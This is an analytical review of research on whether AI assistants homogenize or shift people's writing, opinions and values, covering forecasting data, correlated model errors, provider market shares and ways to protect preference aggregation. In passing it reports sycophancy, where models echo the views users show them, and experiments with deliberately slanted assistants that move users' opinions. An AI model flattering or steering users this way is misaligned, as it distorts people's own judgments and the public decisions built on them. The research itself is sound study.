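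These experiments show that a slanted assistant can move people's average view, including the view they report after they stop writing. The researchers built the slant in, so the experiments don't show that ordinary assistants have slants this strong. The phrase "converged toward the AI's position" also doesn't mean that people came to agree with one another more. When one group works with an assistant that praises social media and another with one that attacks it, the two groups move apart. The population moves together only if most people use assistants that lean the same way.

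### Uniform writing and uniform thinking

A broader claim is that AI is making people's expression and reasoning more alike even when nobody has deliberately slanted it. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) is the main statement of this view, and a version of it appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. Language models learn to continue text in likely ways, so their output tends to favor common phrasings and viewpoints over rare ones. People then absorb that output into their own speech and writing, some of which becomes training data for later models. The training text also overrepresents English speakers and wealthy Western societies, so the models are not neutral to begin with.

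The paper is a review that argues for a position and reports no new experiment. Its evidence is strongest on language. Sourati's earlier work found that writing styles had become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers, which made it harder to infer an author's personality or background from their text. Sourati and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, than people working without it, but different people's ideas overlapped more. Each participant could reasonably feel that the tool had broadened their thinking, even though the group considered a narrower range of ideas.

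The evidence on perspectives is thinner. In one experiment that Sourati and colleagues cite, Indian participants who used an AI assistant to write about topics such as food produced essays that were closer to those of Americans and had fewer local details. The essays thus became less varied and shifted in one direction, in something close to culture. But a writer who leaves a family ritual out of an essay may still care about it. For evidence of changes in attitude, the review relies largely on the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, where the slant was deliberate.

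How much variety people lose also depends on the assistant. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarizes work by Padmakumar and He in which some models made argumentative essays more alike than others did, depending on how varied the models' suggestions were. According to The Brighter Side of News' *AI chatbots are standardizing how people speak, write, and think*, Sourati and his coauthors accept that uniformity can also make communication easier and sometimes protect people from prejudice against their dialect.

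Newer experiments address opinions more directly, but they still mostly measure what people express. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which AI assistance made people's writing more uniform and influenced the views and judgments in it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies readers, and treats distortion as a systematic change in how they perceive a writer and the writer's opinions.

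Such a change matters for preference aggregation even if everyone's values stay the same. Suppose a city uses an AI system to infer what residents want from their letters and online comments. If most residents polish their letters with the same assistant, the system will record the assistant's slant as public opinion. The city could avoid much of this by asking people to rate options directly, but changing the method would not help if the assistant had altered what people want.

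### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

If AI has already changed people's judgment outside experiments, records from before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 might show it. In the single-author preprint *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for such a change on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events and later learn whether they were right. The first of the preprint's three studies examines how similar different models' errors are, and the other two examine whether those errors have spread to people.

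For Study 2, Spiro took 179 yes-or-no questions that were open both before and after the launch. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November 1, 2022 with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. He also asked AI models the same questions. A crowd that moves toward a model's forecast has not necessarily copied it, since both may be moving toward the truth as news comes in. He therefore estimated the two effects together:

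change in crowd forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (model forecast − earlier forecast)

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The coefficient b measures movement toward the truth, and c measures any additional movement toward the models.

Crowd forecasts shifted toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but movement toward the truth accounted for most of that shift. The estimate of b was 0.061 and clearly above zero. The estimate of c was 0.023, meaning that the crowd moved 2.3% of the way toward the models, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.36, 95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073). At the top of that interval, a crowd forecasting 40% when a model forecast 60% would have moved about 1.5 percentage points toward the model.

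Spiro's study is weak evidence that no influence exists. He calculates that if the true effect were as large as his estimate, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting it. He suggests that about 500 questions would be enough for an 80% chance, but his standard error implies closer to 1,300.

The timing is a more serious problem. The second forecast came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people regularly consulted a chatbot. Spiro also measured the pull with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, none of which existed in early 2023, so the forecasters could not have copied them. At best, these models approximate what ChatGPT would have answered at the time. They may also have learned some of the outcomes in training, which would make it harder to tell whether forecasters moved toward the models' answers or toward the truth.

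Spiro also found no loss of variance (p = 0.94) in the crowd's forecasts from one question to another. He did not compare how much individual forecasters disagreed about the same question, which is the variation that matters for independence. Metaculus combines individual forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight, and this median can stay the same even as many of the individual forecasts become more alike.

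In Study 3, Spiro tested whether people had begun to make the same kinds of mistakes as the models by sorting questions into five categories and comparing the average human error in each with the models' error. Before ChatGPT, the errors were already strongly correlated, at 0.87. On technology questions, for example, people and models both overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 percentage points. After the launch, the correlation fell to −0.28, whereas copying the models should have raised it. But there were only five categories, one with just six questions after the launch, so the change could easily be due to chance.

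The similarity before the launch is the more useful finding, though it also falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Spiro attributes it to errors the models inherited from human writing. If so, AI would mostly reinforce errors that people already share. Someone who is too optimistic about technology and asks a chatbot for a second opinion would hear the same optimism, where a skeptical colleague might have corrected it.

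Metaculus forecasters are also unusually hard to mislead. Their average squared error on these questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to defer to it.

### What field data can detect

The largest body of field evidence suggests that people's views are moving apart. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal commenters posted more liberal comments and conservative commenters posted more conservative ones. The shift was large enough to move the median commenter on each side into that side's most extreme 30%. Comments also became less hostile.

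Wang and colleagues cannot observe who used AI, so they estimate AI use from features such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording is. The polarization was concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed the strongest signs of AI assistance. Comments that looked AI-assisted were also more likely to echo the view in the post they answered. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with whatever view they are shown. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why chatbot conversations did not reduce polarization, but they did not test this.

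Sycophancy distorts an average less than a shared slant does. Suppose opinion on a congestion charge averages 60 out of 100, and flattering assistants push everybody 10% further from the midpoint of 50. The average rises only to 61, and the result of a majority vote doesn't change because nobody crosses the midpoint. The errors on the two sides mostly cancel, although people may find it harder to compromise. In the same Reddit data, however, authors near the political center drifted slightly to the left, which may be a sign of a common shift.

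Wang and colleagues' measure calls for some caution because it scores comments by how often they use phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. AI-assisted comments are longer and perhaps more formal, so they might contain more of these phrases even if the commenters have not become more partisan. ChatGPT also appeared three weeks after the 2022 midterm elections. Wang and colleagues ran several checks that make the elections an unlikely explanation, but political events change how people express themselves. Zu (2026) studied 4.3 million conversations between people and AI models in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* and found that American users' messages became more opinionated and more extreme just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election. Conversations in other countries showed no comparable change.

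About 3.9% of the conversations in Zu's data touched on politics, even under a broad definition that includes help with government forms, and most of those were requests for information or help with a document. The conversations came from public datasets and do not represent all AI users, but they suggest that long political discussions like those in the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues are unusual. Drafting and editing are much more typical, so the experiments on writing assistants may be closer to everyday use than they look.

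Existing population surveys don't establish whether AI moves many people's views in the same direction. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses Pew Research Center data to test whether people who use generative AI have different attitudes toward AI in general. It explains that a single survey cannot settle the cause, because using AI may change attitudes, or people with certain attitudes may be more likely to use it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares representative surveys of about 1,500 Swiss residents from before and after ChatGPT's launch. Acceptance of AI fell in four of seven decision-making scenarios. This is a change in a population's attitudes, but it concerns AI itself, and news coverage could explain it just as well as chatbot output could.

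A common shift could be harmful but too small for such surveys to detect. Suppose 10% of voters consult an assistant about an evenly divided referendum, it takes the same side with all of them, and they respond like the participants who went from 50% to 65.2% agreement. The overall vote would move by about 1.5 percentage points, enough to decide the result. But two surveys of 1,500 people each have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is at least about 5 points. Comparing users with nonusers would not solve the problem, because users can influence nonusers. On Reddit, for example, even comments that showed no sign of AI assistance became less hostile.

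Researchers have shown that AI can change what many people write and shift the opinions they report minutes later in the same direction. Nobody has yet shown that it has changed the values of a whole population. The experiments measured attitudes, mostly toward policies, soon after a single task, and a person who comes to favor a wealth tax after a ten-minute chat may care about the same things as before. Sourati and colleagues point out that long-term studies of how reliance on AI affects thinking are missing. The most informative next step would be a trial that randomly assigns people different assistants for months, measures their values as well as their policy views, and measures both again after they have stopped using the assistants.

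## Spreading people across different AI models and providers

If people use different AI assistants, then in the town's average, one assistant's slant toward the garage can partly offset another's toward the park. This helps less the more often different models lean the same way.

### How much of a slant cancels

Call the number of points by which a model moves its users' average rating on a question its push. Suppose that over many questions each model pushes up as often as down, and let r be the correlation between the pushes of any two models. If k models have equal numbers of users, the variance of the average push is the variance of a single model's push multiplied by

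r + (1 − r)/k

This is the calculation behind the effective number of judgments, with models in place of people. Adding models shrinks only the second term.

If a single model typically pushes the town's average by 5 points, spreading people across three unrelated models (r = 0) leaves a third of the variance and reduces the typical push to 2.9 points. With three models and r = 0.77, 85% of the variance remains and the typical push is 4.6 points. Adding more such models can't remove more than 23% of the variance, so the typical push can't fall below about 4.4 points. The figure of 0.77 is a correlation between forecasting errors, used here for illustration. The correlation between models' pushes on people's values could be higher or lower.

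Spreading people across assistants can help majority votes more than it helps averages. Suppose 30% of voters copy an assistant that is right 80% of the time, and the rest are right 60% of the time. If the copiers all use the same assistant, a large crowd is right only when that assistant is, which is 80% of the time. If they divide equally among three assistants that err independently, the crowd is wrong only when all three are, so it is right 99% of the time. But if the three give the same answer on 77% of questions and err independently on the rest, the crowd is right only 84% of the time.

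### How similar different models' errors are

The 0.77 comes from Study 1 of Spiro's preprint on forecasting. He asked three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions, and defined each model's error as its forecast minus the outcome. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's correlated with each of theirs at about 0.75. Dropping the 27% of questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

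Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". But his measure, the correlation between their errors, overstates how alike they are, because both errors in a pair include the same outcome. If two people made up random forecasts independently, without reading the questions, their errors would correlate at 0.86, assuming the forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.2 and half the events happened. Part of any forecasting error is unforeseeable luck. Subtracting a rough estimate of that luck, the Metaculus crowd's average squared error (0.084), from the models' errors lowers their correlation to about 0.5. At that level, averaging three models would leave 67% of a single model's variance.

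As with people, correlation does not measure any constant bias that the models share. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. Spreading people across models averages the models' biases, which can be worse than having everyone use the least biased model. People divided equally among these three would receive an average bias of 11 points, compared with 7 if everyone used Claude.

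*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared far more models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and HuggingFace (349 models). It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

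When two models were both wrong, accurate ones gave the same wrong answer more often than weak ones, even if they came from different companies. In a regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy agreed on about 60% of their joint errors, and two models that were each one standard deviation better than average agreed on about 74%. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, but the two agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, so a person who used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing.

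Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés fit various jobs, a task that relies more on judgment. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. As with Spiro's figure, some of this correlation comes from subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings.

When models agree on a "wrong" answer, sometimes the answer key is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that all 37 models tested tended to choose the same wrong answers on a hard multiple-choice test. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of those, the key was mistaken or the question had more than one correct answer. As models improve, faulty questions will make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", which could explain part of the link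 between accuracy and agreement.

### The dispute over how to measure agreement

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a more fundamental criticism in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues.) To say that models agree too much, a researcher must first decide how much agreement to expect from unrelated models. That expectation is the null model, and different reasonable choices lead to very different conclusions.

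The simplest null model uses only each model's overall accuracy. Suppose two unrelated models both get 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and half the questions are easy. Each is right 60% of the time overall, so the null model predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 52% of questions. The true figure is 70%, because both do well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones. A researcher who ignored difficulty would see a correlation of about 0.38 between the two unrelated models.

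Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two leaderboards with a null model that allows for difficulty. Most of the apparent correlation on Helm disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any pattern of agreement.

The result also depends on which models a researcher includes. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, these seemed unrelated because any question they all missed counted as hard. The correlation appeared once the sample included other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. The test can therefore miss the similarity in a set of very similar models. Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the Helm models are independent or too alike for the test to detect a correlation. The HuggingFace models fell into clusters that matched their developers and model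 families better than their skills, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some real monoculture.

This is a strong objection to the claim that models agree because they are copies of one another, but it does much less to show that aggregating their answers works. The analysis treats a question as difficult if all the models tend to give the same wrong answer, so the null model predicts that they will choose it. As with the earlier choice of which facts to hold fixed, this can make the errors count as independent without making the crowd's answer any more accurate.

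The dispute matters for choosing a remedy. If models make the same mistakes because they have similar origins, building one with a different origin could help. But if the cause is that certain questions mislead anyone who learns from the available evidence, a new model will probably make the same mistakes. Researchers don't yet know how much of the agreement comes from each cause. For pure questions of value, which have no right answer, they would first have to decide what "difficulty" means.

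### Do models also share values?

Some studies have compared models' opinions instead of their errors. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) estimates how strongly each of several models favors one opinion over its opposite across many topics. Most pairs of models leaned the same way more often than not, and models from the same family were the most alike. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tests models in multi-stage political role-play. All the models supported free speech and opposed teaching gender theory in elementary schools, but they differed on other topics. Most of them argued both sides and then settled on a compromise. This habit is a common influence toward the middle, even if the models disagree about where the middle is.

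The most detailed comparison is *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025). Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the acts in 116 short scenarios were, on a scale from 0 to 4. A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same scenarios. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The scenarios test six kinds of moral concern from a psychological theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

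Kirgis found that, on average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the public did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Models from the same company resembled one another, but there were differences between companies. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the public. Almost every company's larger, more capable models were further from the public than its smaller ones, in the same direction.

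If models' moral ratings indicate how they influence people, spreading users across companies would cancel some of the differences between companies but not the lean they share. That lean may grow as models improve. Kirgis calls his results preliminary because he had few questions and only one human sample. He also measured models' answers, not their effects on users. Hewitt and colleagues did measure changes in people, but their experiment was too small to rule out modest differences between models.

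### Variety within a single model

Two people who use the same model may still get different answers, particularly if they word their questions differently. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, in 200 wordings, and broke the answers into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims with the same meaning and scored each model by the number of equally common claims that would give the same spread. A model that makes a hundred different claims equally often scores 100, and it scores less if a few of those claims dominate.

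The best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, so the web pages were at least 18.7% more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the paper's averages put that difference at about 16%.

Diversity has generally risen since late 2022 in every model family except Qwen, a more encouraging trend than the press release suggests. Letting models consult web pages raised their diversity scores by about 70% on average compared with answering from memory. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more. For five of eight countries, the models' claims about local people and events matched the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one,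 and the reverse was true for none.

These figures measure variety within each model, so we can't use them to estimate how much a second provider would add. Two models could each repeat a narrow set of claims and still have few claims in common. But the figures suggest that a provider could reduce how much it pushes its users in the same direction by drawing on more varied sources. Adding randomness to the output may not be enough, since Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and others in which changing a model's settings and prompts did not fix the sameness of its answers.

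### Why separate companies build similar models

Spiro offers three possible explanations. Developers train on much of the same public internet, so their models pick up the same facts, assumptions and blind spots. They then refine the models using people's ratings of the models' answers, and may end up rewarding the same idea of a helpful reply. Nearly all the models also use the same basic design, the transformer. His study can't separate these causes. Kirgis suspects the differences between companies come from the later refinement, but he has no direct evidence of that.

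Competition also makes models more alike, because every company wants its model to be right. As models improve, they make the same correct claims and may also be misled by the same evidence. Some of this convergence is desirable. If three companies' models all learn that the lot floods every spring, the town gains nothing by finding another that hasn't. Diversity helps when models have different slants, but it does harm if it comes from some of them lacking the facts.

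### How people are spread today

Most people use one of three companies' assistants, but estimates of how evenly users are split among them vary widely. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb that ChatGPT's share of web visits to AI assistants fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) puts the share at 56.6% in October. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* cites figures from the firm Sensor Tower that give a ChatGPT share of 46.4% in May, when it had 1.11 billion monthly users. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports a much higher share, 81.4% from July to September, from a study by the marketing agency Graphite that also used Similarweb's data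 but included mobile apps.

When models have unequal numbers of users, 1/k in the formula becomes the sum of the models' squared shares of users. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equally used assistants that would spread people equally well. In the table, each company's assistant counts as one model, and its share is assumed to reflect its influence.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Equivalent number of equally used assistants | Variance left if r = 0 | Variance left if r = 0.77 |
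|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 2.5 | 40% | 86% |
| Monthly users, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3.3 | 31% | 84% |
| Web and app visits, July–September 2026 | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% | 1.5 | 67% | 92% |

When models' slants correlate at r = 0.77, it hardly matters which measure is right, though it would matter a great deal if the slants were unrelated. Even equal market shares would change little at that correlation. A government that broke up the largest provider without making the models less alike would therefore do very little to protect aggregation.

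None of these measures covers all exposure. Infobae notes that web visit counts miss Copilot, which is built into Windows and Office, and other companies' use of DeepSeek's open model. Google now shows AI-written summaries on 62% of searches in the United States, according to Graphite, so one company's model reaches many people who never chose an assistant.

### Four ways to spread people out

The easiest approach is to let people choose for themselves, as they do now. Nobody has to organize it or use a model they dislike. But people choose assistants for their features or price, or because they came with a phone, and choosing this way does nothing to make the models' slants cancel out. Few people compare answers from different models, either. The analytics firm Apptopia estimates that only 20% of chatbot users had at least two of the apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier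 (Kantrowitz 2026, *New Data*).

Random assignment would suit an organized process better than a market. A city that offers residents an AI assistant during a public consultation could assign each of them one of several models at random, so their politics wouldn't affect which model they got. Any difference between the groups' average ratings, beyond what chance would produce, would also estimate the difference in how the models shift ratings. With 1,000 residents in each group and a standard deviation of 20 in the ratings, the city could reliably detect a difference of about 2.5 points. To estimate the shift that all the models share, it would need another group with no assistant. The city would still have to decide whether a shift meant that the assistants had distorted people's judgments or helped them learn, and it couldn't control which assistants people use at home.

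Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If all the firms used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When 20 firms each drew a model at random, about 20% got none. Random assignment helped most of the applicants whom a single model would have shut out, but because the models ranked applicants similarly, far more people went without an interview than the 0.3% expected from unrelated rankings.

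A third approach is to train models to hold different values. The correlation between them could then fall below zero, and if two models pushed people equally hard in opposite directions, their effects would cancel completely. The clusters that Kirgis found suggest that companies already produce models with different moral leanings, perhaps unintentionally. On pure questions of value, this is the only approach that directly lowers r, but somebody has to choose the set of values. A designer who gives four out of five models some version of the same outlook will move the average toward that outlook, and so gains influence over the result by choosing which views get a model. On questions of fact, training models to disagree means training some of them to give wrong answers.

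Finally, each person could consult a panel of several models. If people move in proportion to the average advice they receive, showing everyone three models has the same effect on the town's average as giving each model to a third of the town. But the panel also lets people notice that the models disagree and weigh their reasons. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate when two copies of the same system argued for opposite answers, which suggests that this can help a lot. It also suggests that one provider could offer much of the benefit by presenting the best case for each side, if its model can argue both sides well.

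### What diversity costs

Some people would have to use a weaker model. Suppose the best model typically misleads its users by 10 points. Moving half of them to a second model with unrelated errors improves the town's average only if that model typically misleads its users by less than 17.3 points. If the two models' errors correlate at 0.77, the limit is 11.3 points. Accurate models tend to have the most similar errors, so the models that differ may be mainly the less accurate ones. The town would also have to explain to some residents why their neighbors got better advice, which is a problem for a process that is supposed to look fair to the people who lose.

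With free choice, people might also sort themselves by politics. Suppose 55% of a town uses an assistant that moves its users six points to the left, and 45% uses one that moves them six points to the right. The average moves only 0.6 points to the left, so the aggregate is fairly safe. But if the first group was already on the left and the second on the right, the gap between them grows by 12 points. Compromise becomes harder, and each side can say that a company steered the other. Random assignment avoids this because supporters of every party would use both assistants.

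Weak evidence suggests that people choose assistants partly on political grounds. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT uninstalls rose around the time of OpenAI's reported partnership with the US Department of Defense in February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, Infobae reports. Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl that month, which may explain part of the rise. Neither report shows how people vote who switched assistants, or whether the new assistants then changed their views.

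Panels have a different problem, which Sasahara and colleagues analyzed mathematically. Consulting more advisers makes the majority more likely to be right, but it also makes visible disagreement more likely. In their analysis, a panel is split if at least two advisers are on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel splits on 61% of questions. A user who takes a split as a sign that nobody knows the answer would ignore very reliable advice.

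When each adviser is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below that level, a split becomes more likely once there are enough advisers, starting at 14 if each is right 70% of the time and at six if each is right 60% of the time. But most people would not consult 20 models. By the same formula, five advisers who are each right 90% of the time would split on only about 8% of questions.

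Sasahara and colleagues collected no data from users, so their claim that splits confuse people is a hypothesis. They cite an experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba in which a single dissenting AI adviser made people less likely to conform to the majority, but wider disagreement confused them. Losing some confidence after a close vote is also reasonable. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 85% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

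In Sasahara and colleagues' simulations, panels with correlated errors split less often than independent ones. A panel of near-copies would therefore be easier to use, but its agreement would be weaker evidence that an answer is right. A provider that chose its panel by user satisfaction could end up removing the models whose disagreement made the panel useful.

Showing users a single combined answer, along with the vote and an explanation of how much disagreement to expect, can reduce confusion. Sasahara and colleagues recommend this only for questions with a correct answer, such as whether two drugs interact. If the question is whether a policy is fair, a combined answer could hide a legitimate disagreement from millions of people. A resident deciding between the park and the garage is better off knowing that the models disagree, even if that makes the choice harder.

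## Recording judgments before people are exposed to AI

Having people use different assistants does not remove biases the assistants share. Another defense is to record people's judgments before a specified exposure to AI and keep them as a baseline.

A city consulting its residents about a congestion charge can ask each of them for a rating before letting them talk to an AI system. That record is minutes old, covers one question and shows the effect of one conversation. Researchers can also use surveys from before chatbots became common. These cover whole populations and might show the effect of years of living with AI, but only on questions those surveys included.

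### Answering before the advice

In a consultation, each resident first rates the charge without seeing an AI system's answer or anyone else's. The city stores the rating with a timestamp, in a form that nobody can edit later. The resident then reads or discusses the AI system's advice and gives a revised rating, which the city stores alongside the original. At the end, the city combines the original ratings into one result and the revised ratings into another.

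In the running example, the original ratings average 50 and the revised ones 57, so the session moved opinion by seven points. This estimate is precise because it compares each person's two ratings. Everyone's rating rises by either 10 points or none, so with 1,000 residents the standard error of the average change is about 0.15 points. It would be about 0.9 if the city asked one random thousand before the advice and a different thousand after. Real people's ratings also vary at random, which increases the standard error, and some people change their answer just because they have thought about the question for longer. To account for such changes, Hewitt and colleagues, who used this order in their experiment on everyday chatbots, had a control group chat about travel.

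In *Recursive Organization Improvement*, Wang (2026) models teams of people and AI agents who review software, and points out that the time stamp on a public review shows when it was posted, not what the reviewer had already read. To know that, the team needs a separate record of who saw what. Wang also describes a case in which the public record looks the same whether two reviewers share an error or one copied the other. Similarly, if a resident asks ChatGPT about the charge at breakfast and gives a "private" answer at noon, the time stamp on the answer won't show that the resident consulted ChatGPT first.

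### Results on tasks with known answers

Researchers can score this approach when the right answer is known. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared two ways of using the same AI system. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In their hybrid confirmation tree, described earlier, a second person breaks ties between a person and an AI.

They used ten existing datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. Doctors diagnosed skin cancer and growths in the colon. Other participants judged whether videos were deepfakes, whether headlines were true, whether hotel reviews were genuine, whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), though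 the intervals for four individual datasets included zero.

That advantage depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77% of cases. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the tree gives the AI's answer a vote. If those gaps stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage with an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

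A city that wants to protect people's judgment and not give the AI a vote should care more about how the advice affected people. Berger and colleagues also estimated how accurate people were without advice, so we can calculate the effect by subtraction. Seeing the AI's answer made people about 5.5 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong.

People were somewhat less likely to switch to the AI's answer if they had started out right. They switched to its wrong answer 20% of the time, while people who started out wrong switched to its correct answer 34% of the time. In the copying model described earlier, a 20% switching rate means that a large crowd choosing between two options can outvote a wrong AI only if its members are privately right more than 62.5% of the time. Counting their private answers instead would lower that threshold to 50%.

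However, people who answer privately can still make the same errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person, who never saw the AI's answer, was right only 47% of the time. People evidently got many of the same cases wrong as the AI did.

Berger and colleagues' earlier paper on the tree shows how much such shared errors reduce accuracy. Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then the first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases. In another 26.6%, they disagree and the second person picks the right answer, so the total accuracy is 82.6%, higher than the AI alone or a majority of three people (78.4%). On the six real datasets in that paper, the tree beat even groups of 15 people, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six. The remaining argument for the tree is that a person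 approves every decision and can be held responsible for it.

Both papers recombine answers that other researchers had already collected, so neither tested the tree on live decisions. Most of the AI systems in *Beyond AI advice* were image classifiers or other specialized models that gave a label or a probability. Only the headline task used a chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. In 16 of the comparisons, people also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words. The tree was more accurate in 11 of these and less accurate in three, all from the hotel reviews, where people without help were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A current chatbot that can argue for its answer might well sway people more than any of these systems did.

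### Using the method on questions of value

The congestion charge has no answer key, so the city can't check whether the private average of 50 or the revised average of 57 is closer to what residents want. It knows only that the assistant did not influence the 50 during the session. The city would also have little reason to copy the whole tree, because counting an AI system's opinion as a vote on a question of value gives the system standing, which is a much bigger decision than asking it for advice.

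The city then has to choose which ratings to count. The original ratings leave out anything residents learned, but the revised ones include the slant along with the learning. I suggest publishing both results and, if they differ a lot, reading what the assistant told people. This only works if somebody has the time and authority to act on what they find.

First answers are also often uninformed. The city can reduce this problem by giving everyone the same short factual briefing before the original rating, so that the later change reflects the assistant and not the basic facts. Keeping that briefing neutral is hard, as it is for the organizers of deliberative polls, and having an AI system draft it would defeat the purpose. People who have committed to an answer may also resist changing it, whether the arguments against it are good or bad.

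### What old surveys recorded

Someone who gives an original rating in 2026 may have used chatbots for years. Researchers who want judgments from before chatbots have to use old surveys.

The World Values Survey is the best-known candidate. Since 1981, its researchers have interviewed people around the world in waves several years apart, mostly face to face and usually with at least 1,000 adults per country. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, so nearly all of it predates ChatGPT. Interviewers ask how important family, work, religion and politics are in a person's life, and which qualities, such as obedience, imagination or tolerance, children should learn at home. They ask people to rate how justifiable abortion, divorce and cheating on taxes are on a ten-point scale. They also ask people to choose between priorities, such as protecting the environment and economic growth.

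These are much closer to values than a rating of one policy is, but they leave large gaps. The seventh wave has no questions about whether AI systems deserve moral consideration or how far to let one make public decisions, and AI companies have an obvious interest in the answers to both. Nobody can reliably work out a person's view of a congestion charge from the general questions, either. Someone who puts the environment ahead of growth may still oppose the charge because it is hard on poor drivers. And if someone rates the justifiability of divorce 7 out of 10, the score doesn't show what they would give up for it, which an AI system would need to know to make trade-offs on their behalf.

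The World Values Survey also draws a new sample for each wave. It can show that a country's average has moved, but not which people changed their minds. To follow individuals, researchers need a panel, a group of people they question repeatedly. The Dutch LISS panel, for example, has run since 2007 and includes questions on politics and values. Such panels cover few countries, and people drop out of them.

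### When exposure began

The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 is a reasonable cutoff for excluding the influence of chatbots, but it is too late for excluding the influence of AI in general. Machine learning systems had already been choosing the posts and videos people saw for years, and a ranked news feed counts as exposure if exposure means contact with AI output that could have influenced a judgment. A researcher who wanted to exclude feeds as well would have to go back more than a decade, to a population that differs from today's in many other ways. The COVID-19 pandemic also complicates the last survey waves before ChatGPT's release, because it fell in the middle of them.

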